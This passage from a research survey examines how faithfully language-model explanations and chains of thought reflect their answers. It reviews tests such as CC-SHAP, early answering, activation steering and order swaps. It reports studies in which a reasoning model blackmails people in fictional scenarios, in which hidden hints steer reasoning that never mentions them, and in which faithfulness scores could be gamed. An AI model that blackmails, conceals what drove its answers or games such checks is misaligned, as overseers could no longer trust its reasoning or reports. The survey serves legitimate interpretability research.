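Other studies found weaker trends. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* found no trend with size between 7 and 40 billion parameters, though it ran the counterfactual test and several others with only 100 items per task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found steady improvement with size in Qwen 3, an upward trend in Gemma 3 and no clear trend among commercial models. It suggests that size helps only up to a modest level of ability. It measures how well explanations help an observer predict the model's answers, not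 whether they mention an inserted word, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result.

Siegel and colleagues are cautious about what the improvement means for oversight. On commonsense questions, an accurate model can probably give an explanation that is both plausible and faithful. Those goals would conflict for a model that used a forbidden cue or had something to hide, but these datasets don't create that situation. The paper also describes ways a model trained on the correlational scores might cheat, for example by listing only adjectives and adverbs.

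### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank make a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the process that produced the answer, and that none of the existing tests examines that process. The tests construct special inputs and check whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, so they measure self-consistency. A model could be self-consistent even if it used entirely separate parameters to produce its answers and its explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they describe their own measure as a test of self-consistency too.

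That measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It starts from Shapley values. To find a token's value, the method hides different subsets of the input and records how much the probability of an output token changes when the input token is added back. It averages over a random sample of subsets, because the number of possible ones doubles with every token. It then divides each value by the sum of the absolute values, so that the contributions for a short answer and a long explanation are on the same scale:

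$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

For an explanation, it averages these ratios over all output tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, which is 1 if they are proportional, about 0 if unrelated, and negative if opposed.

If three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the explanation, the products add up to 0.33, the vector lengths of the two lists are 0.68 and 0.62, and the score is about 0.79. The third word lowers the score because it counted slightly against the answer but in favor of the explanation. Admoni and colleagues later made a similar comparison with rank correlations, and the agreement test of Wiegreffe and colleagues shares its underlying idea.

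CC-SHAP works in both orders, and Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to 11 models. Averaging their scores over the 11 gives:

| Task | Explanation after the answer | Explanation before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| ComVE | 0.03 | 0.06 |

All of these are near zero, and the better order varies by model. The explain-first lead on ComVE comes entirely from GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that scored 0.35 with the explanation first but whose answers were at chance level. Without GPT-2, both orders average 0.03. Many of the other models were not much better at the tasks. On e-SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, accuracies ranged from 21% to 54%. The comparison also covers only the words of the original input, so it doesn't measure how much an answer depends on the explanation before it.

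Parcalabescu and Frank found that existing tests often contradicted one another. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% on many tests because it did not respond to changes in its input, which some tests count as faithful and others as unfaithful. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the counterfactual test, and it showed why an explanation can omit the change that flipped the label. In one example, inserting a word left the input's contributions to the answer about the same for most models, but changed its contributions to the explanation.

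In the same paper, Parcalabescu and Frank note that the 2024 CCT compares probabilities, which avoids the need for someone to judge the meaning of output texts. In their 2025 reply, Siegel and colleagues read this as a claim that probabilities separate a test of faithfulness from one of self-consistency, and they answer that the phi-CCT gives nearly the same results without them. This doesn't address the main objection, because Parcalabescu and Frank class the CCT as a self-consistency test even with the probabilities.

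A better reply is that the counterfactual test does give evidence about causes. If the label changes after one insertion and the model isn't choosing its words at random, the insertion caused the change, whatever happened inside the network. The objection is stronger when applied to explanations. A model might mention "exultantly" because it used the word, or because anyone reading the sentence would guess that the word matters. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, in which seven measures often did no better than chance on models whose true reasons were known, is a practical reason to take the objection seriously.

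### Predicting the model's next answer

A model's explanations may contain only what anyone would guess, which is also a problem for tests of counterfactual simulatability. In these tests, an observer uses the model's explanation of one answer to predict its answer to a related question.

In a 2024 paper, Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They measured only how accurate the predictions were with the explanation available. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes one of their examples, in which a model explains that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The observer then has to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include the weight the model assumes for a dollar bill, so the observer might have to guess even if the explanation is faithful.

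*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, whose authors include Noah Siegel, changes the method in two ways. It takes its related questions from real records, such as two patients in a heart disease dataset who differ in at most two features, and it subtracts what the observer can predict without the explanation. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the related question, and predicts the answer to the latter with and without the explanation. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

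$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For Qwen 3 0.6B, whose explanations raised accuracy from 65.73% to 69.51%, the gain is 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, or 11.0%.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The average gain varied more by dataset, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

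A model that gives different answers to the same question cannot get a perfect score. The researchers sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-32B and calculated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains some of the shortfall but not most of it.

Some explanations made the predictions worse. For the ten models the paper lists, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in between 5.8% and 15.1% of cases. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The principle couldn't have decided both cases.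 A test that looked for the word "men" in the explanation might have detected this case too, but the prediction test doesn't depend on particular words.

To find out whether the explanations contained more than anyone could guess, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The observers still improved, but by less:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
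|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which the study takes as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The table also shows that explanations from an outsider who knows only the question and the answer produce about nine tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit to observers therefore comes from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer, and only the remainder can come from the model's knowledge of its own decision.

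The study randomly varied whether the models gave the answer or the explanation first, so its main figures combine the two orders. The visible order may matter less for most of these models than it did for Llama 2, because all the families except Gemma 3 can write a reasoning trace, a long chain of thought before the final response. A response that begins with the label may therefore still follow a lot of reasoning. The researchers also gave the observers these traces instead of the explanations written for users, and report the same conclusions. The traces help predict the model's answer to a related question, but they could do so even if the answer only agreed with the written reasoning and did not depend on it.

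## Does the label follow when the explanation is changed?

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's next answer even if it did not influence the last one. The direct test of influence is to change the explanation, keep the question the same, and see whether the label changes.

When the label comes first, rewriting the explanation can't change the label, because the model has already computed it. An experimenter could ask the model to answer again after reading the new explanation, but that produces a second label in the explain-then-predict order. When the explanation comes first, experimenters have to measure whether rewriting it changes the label. Training doesn't determine this, as the toy example of two models with equal loss showed.

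### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and removing the reasoning

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic carried out the best-known set of such measurements in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant and eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences, and then asked the model for the single most likely answer. They altered the reasoning in four ways:

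- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer at that point.
- **Adding mistakes:** have another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing:** have a model that can't see the question reword the start of the reasoning, then let the original model continue.
- **Filler:** replace the reasoning with a row of dots.

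For the first two interventions, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area over the curve. An area of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer, and a larger area means the answer changed more often.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes |
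|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
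| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The accuracy gain from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point but influenced the answers more than on any other task except AQuA.

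One AQuA problem shows what following the reasoning can look like. In a fictional population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the share of the whole population that owns at least four. The model correctly worked out 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the correct figure in the question, the model continued to 6%, which wasn't an option, and then answered 4.67%.

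Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't raise accuracy above the level without reasoning, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the gains. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model's choice of words probably didn't carry hidden useful information. But average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

Lanham and colleagues measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they answered with reasoning rather than without it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems with two to sixteen numbers, changes became rarer as the models grew and as the problems became easier. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger models as less faithful. In the terms used here, the larger models relied less on their reasoning, probably because they could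 often answer without it. Siegel and colleagues later found that larger models are better at mentioning the words that changed their labels. The two findings are compatible because the tests measure different properties.

All of these answers came after the reasoning, as did those in the companion paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), which compares ordinary chain of thought with formats that break a question into subquestions. On every task, corrupting the reasoning changed the answer most often in one of these formats, factored decomposition, and least often in ordinary chain of thought. How much the answer depends on the reasoning can therefore vary a good deal even when the order stays the same.

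### Does the reasoning change the model's first answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, repeated the early-answering test on newer models. They used commonsense, law-school admission and science questions, on which reasoning was mostly known to help little. They compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, and with distilled models, trained to reason by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model.

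The distilled models changed their answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. But the distilled models started out much more uncertain, and a model that first guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. The 65% figure therefore shows that these models needed to write something before answering, but not that each step of their reasoning mattered.

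An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model could consider the alternatives and return to its first choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. The probability stayed mostly flat for instruction-tuned models, except on hard science questions, and rose for distilled models, often sharply at the last step. For one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the probability shifted clearly even on questions where the answer stayed the same.

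They also added misleading cues to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested option. In two distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue still influenced the answer, raising the probability of the suggested option step by step. In the reasoning models, the probability was high from the start and stayed there, so the text had little influence on the answer, even when it stated that the cue had decided it.

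*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already strongly favored one option, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak.

### Where the answer settles

If the answer changes during the reasoning, one can ask when it stops changing. Researchers at the University of Groningen and three other universities measured this for models that write a long thinking block before they respond (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*). They cut the block off after each sentence, forced an immediate answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest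 single increase:

$$i^*=\arg\max_{i}\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

Confidence in the final answer usually rises abruptly during the reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came after 43–68% of the reasoning in that model, depending on the task, but after only 13–23% in Google's Gemma 4 26B. Models often had fairly high confidence in one or more wrong answers and dropped them before the jump, then kept hedging and rechecking afterward even though their confidence in the final answer stayed high.

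Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every one where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. That was sensible for finding out where the reasoning takes effect, but it left only questions where the reasoning mattered, so we can't tell from the study how often a model has settled on its answer before the first sentence.

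They also altered the text directly. On AIME contest problems, they shifted a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5, either before or after the boundary, and measured how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, altered up to the boundary | Answer kept, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

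Scalena and colleagues conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little or no impact on the answer. That holds when this reasoning is removed, but altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. The two columns are also not quite comparable. In the first condition the text ended at the boundary, so the model had to answer right after reading wrong numbers, whereas in the second it still had all the correct reasoning up to the boundary.

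Late text can matter partly because it often states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models work towards an answer while writing, with fewer than 4% of the eventually correct answers available after the first step. But when a model reads a finished chain that contains an explicit answer, it tends to repeat that answer and disregard the steps. An experimenter who corrupts a middle step but leaves the closing "so the answer is 12" in place may therefore see no change in the model's answer and wrongly infer that the model ignores its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by having the model rewrite everything after the mistake. AIME answers are whole numbers, so some of the numbers altered after the boundary in the Groningen experiment were presumably the answer itself.

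When a model is forced to answer early, its answer may reflect the demand to answer more than what the model had concluded. *Drop the Act* (2026) gives an example from school mathematics in which a model has worked out that a special gem extends a javelin's range to 1,200 feet. If stopped there, it answers 1,200, an intermediate result, but one step later it gives the right answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, handles this problem by discarding responses that resume the calculation. It also distinguishes an answer that is available at one point from an answer that remains correct at every later point, which is a stricter requirement.

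*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses the stricter requirement to study errors on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made with chain of thought, the model had settled on its wrong option by the middle of the reasoning. In the paper's plotted average, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, and the wrong one took the lead within the first quarter. If that is typical, the reasoning changed the answer from right to wrong in many of these errors.

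Where a model appears to settle on an answer also depends on how this is measured. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, judged the steps of each chain from their text. By that measure, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.8 Flash settled once, in the last fifth of the chain, while GPT-5.6 Luna had two peaks, one about a third of the way through and one near the end. The Groningen study puts the boundary of a closely related Gemma model much earlier. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a text can read as if the model is still deciding when a forced answer would already be stable.

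### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Kyle Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's activations predict its answer before it starts to reason. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of questions with two possible answers. For each question, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's position along that direction predicts the model's answer.

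The study scored these predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. Every model scored at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and judging whether social behavior is acceptable. Scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on sports questions and only from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the answer seems to form during the reasoning when the reasoning is needed. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

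Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by pushing the activations along it while the model was writing. This reversed many answers, and in every combination it did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. One model first said correctly that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was implausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and then called the sentence plausible. This case is ambiguous because the push acted on every word, including the answer, so either the false premise or the push itself could have produced the yes. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so the label plainly didn't depend on the stated argument.

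On Anachronisms, replacing the models' reasoning with dots seldom changed the answer. But when Cox and colleagues inserted a mistake implying the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half of the time. These models therefore show almost no reliance on the explanation when we test by removing it, but a lot when we test by contradicting it. The same difference appeared after the commitment boundary, where deleting the text did no harm but altering its numbers sometimes did. A model that has already settled on an answer can still change it when given contradictory text.

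### The objection that nobody would write this

An experimenter may write a misleading explanation that the model would never produce. The model's reaction might then reflect confusion at strange text more than how it uses its own explanations. Zaman and Srivastava raise this concern about truncation, which can leave a nonsensical sentence. They used edited models to test whether the four Lanham interventions could distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and the results depended heavily on the model. On simple factual questions, replacing the explanation with filler ranked the faithful one higher 82% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B and 28% of the time for Gemma 2 9B. Paraphrasing, which keeps the text natural, was the most reliable of the seven methods they tested, but it never exceeded 61%. Their experiment concerns faithfulness, so the interventions could still be measuring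 reliance correctly.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the objection most directly in *Thought Branches*. They call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written it. To avoid such edits, they stop the model at a given sentence, have it write many continuations, and pick one with the desired meaning. They compared the two methods in fictional scenarios where a reasoning model may blackmail someone, for example by threatening to reveal an affair. The inserted sentences expressed, for example, doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options.

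Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other responses, hardly changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences resampled from the model at that point changed it much more, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate the influence of reasoning, partly because the model corrects or overwrites text that doesn't fit. The immediate effects were more similar. In the blackmail scenario, the nearby text showed a change of plan after 67.4% of the resampled sentences and 62.0–64.7% of the others.

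An artificial edit still has a real effect. A language model computes its next word from the text in its context, which contains no record of who wrote it, so a handwritten sentence has the same effect as an identical resampled one. But the choice of replacement matters, because the effect of an implausible sentence is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use, and the error can go in either direction. The blackmail edits understated the influence of the reasoning, whereas the misleading arguments about anachronisms may have overstated it, because a model that had the right answer would seldom argue for the wrong one.

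Scalena and colleagues respond by cutting the text without rewriting it, so every word the model reads before the cut is its own. They acknowledge that demanding an answer is also an intervention, since the model might otherwise have continued to deliberate. Macar and colleagues kept the text natural but changed what caused it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 where the hint worked. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of that chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times.

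The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was moved, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint itself was gone, so its influence must have come through the moved text. This is strong evidence that the label relied on the reasoning in these cases, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the questions and chains were selected for having the effect.

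Even when an edit reads naturally, the test needs a baseline for how often the model changes its answer without any edit. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and can react to a change in punctuation. They mainly criticize tests that edit the input, but the argument applies equally to edited explanations. If a model changes 10% of its answers when nothing is edited, a 12% change after an edit is little evidence that it relies on the explanation.

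### Swapping the order in vision-language models

An experimenter can also move the explanation without changing its wording. Liang, Rippe and colleagues did this at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, using two 7-billion-parameter models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Each model wrote a short explanation before or after its answer, in a single response with no further chain of thought. The study reports the accuracy of each order and how often the two orders gave the same answer, which it calls consistency.

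The table shows some of the results. The figures for contradictions come from the image version of e-SNLI and are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. The last four rows come from Winoground, where the model must match a caption to one of two similar images.

| Model and task | Explanation first | Label first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy questions about photos | 86.2% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
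| Qwen, contradictions | 79.2% | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, contradictions, after fine-tuning | 87.4% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen, caption matching the first image | 71.5% | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen, caption matching the second image | 55.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| LLaVA, caption matching the first image | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| LLaVA, caption matching the second image | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.7% |

Liang and colleagues assume that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the order should make little difference to the answer. A large difference would then indicate that the explanation has no causal connection with the decision. But an explanation that comes before the label and changes it clearly has a causal effect on it. Liang and colleagues seem to accept this in their conclusion where, contrary to their premise, they interpret the differences as evidence that explanations "interact directly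 with the reasoning process".

LLaVA's results count against the premise. On the last task, it chose the first image almost every time, whichever caption it received, so its answers were 98.7% consistent between the orders. By the premise, this would be the most faithful behavior in the table, even though the answers hardly depended on the caption, let alone on an explanation.

Real dependence on the explanation doesn't have to appear as an order effect either. A model could settle on a label, write it into the explanation and then copy it from there. It would give the same answers in both orders, yet editing the explanation could change the label completely. The anachronism questions come close to this case, since removing the reasoning made little difference and contradicting it made a large one. Swapping the order resembles the removal test because it compares a label that follows the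 model's own explanation with one that follows none, and it never presents the model with a different explanation.

An order effect shows that something before the label affected it, but not necessarily the explanation. The instructions also come before the label, and they specify different formats in the two conditions. Qwen also produced more responses that the scoring program couldn't parse when it explained first, which can lower both accuracy and consistency. On Winoground, its average accuracy over the two caption tasks was nearly the same in both orders, at 63.5% and 62.5%. Assuming every response named an image, it chose the second image in 42% of cases when it explained first and in 70% when it answered first. Much of the order effect here looks like a change in position preference.

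Fine-tuning raised Qwen's consistency on contradictions from 58.1% to 93.5%. Liang and colleagues trained each model on both orders with the same explanations, so it learned to give the correct label in both, and two sets of mostly correct answers will mostly agree. Their examples show that the labels can agree even when an explanation contradicts them. When asked what some orange vehicles at an airport were for, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly answered "air traffic" in both orders, but in the label-first order it explained that they were passenger shuttles. Before fine-tuning, Qwen answered "shuttle" in both orders, even though in the explanation-first order it had just written that the vehicles were not "shuttles for passengers".

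Liang and colleagues mention in passing a check that is closer to a test of whether the models relied on the explanations. When given human-written explanations for the photo questions, both models answered almost perfectly. After writing their own explanations, they had scored about 86% and 77% on the easy questions. The labels did follow a changed explanation, but the human-written explanations probably gave the answer away. The result therefore shows that the models could read the answer from the text, but not that they needed the argument.

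### Hidden reasoning, then an answer, then an explanation

The models in the DFKI study write one explanation. A reasoning model often writes two, a thinking block that the user may not see and a visible explanation that follows the answer. If $r$ is the thinking block, $y$ the label and $e$ the visible explanation, the model generates

$$p(r\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,r)\;p(e\mid x,r,y).$$

When a model writes a thinking block $r$, then a label $y$, then an explanation $e$, the user sees what looks like predict-then-explain. Editing $e$ can't change $y$, which has already been generated. But $r$ comes before the label, so the model is explaining first with respect to $r$, and how much $y$ relies on it has to be measured. Whether the label depends on the explanation can therefore have two answers for the same response, depending on which text a study altered.

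| Study | Text altered | How |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Visible reasoning before the answer | Cut off, given a mistake, reworded or replaced with dots |
| Cox and colleagues | Visible reasoning before the answer, and internal activations | Replaced with dots or a misleading version; activations pushed towards yes or no |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Visible reasoning or, in models that have one, the thinking block | Cut off after each step |
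| Scalena and colleagues | Thinking block | Cut off after each sentence; numbers altered |
| Macar and colleagues | Thinking block | Sentences inserted or resampled; text moved to another prompt |
| Liang and colleagues | None | Visible explanation moved before or after the answer |

None of these studies edits a visible explanation that follows a thinking block. If the explanation comes after the answer, editing it can't change the label. If the user asks for the explanation first, the label comes after both the thinking block and the explanation and could depend on either. Separating the two effects would require changing only the explanation while keeping the thinking block fixed. The closest evidence is the experiment that edited numbers after the commitment boundary. With the early reasoning intact, 95% of answers stayed the same after light editing and 72% after heavy editing. But the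 edited text was still inside the thinking block, and a model may treat an explanation addressed to the user differently.

The thinking block also weakens comparisons that swap the visible order of the label and explanation, because the label follows a long chain of thought either way. A small order effect in such a model is therefore not evidence that its labels are independent of its reasoning.

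A visible explanation that comes after the label can still influence the model's later answers, because it is part of the context when the user asks a second question. Scalena and colleagues mention that text written after a model has settled on its answer might support later turns, but their method can't detect this because it measures only the first answer.
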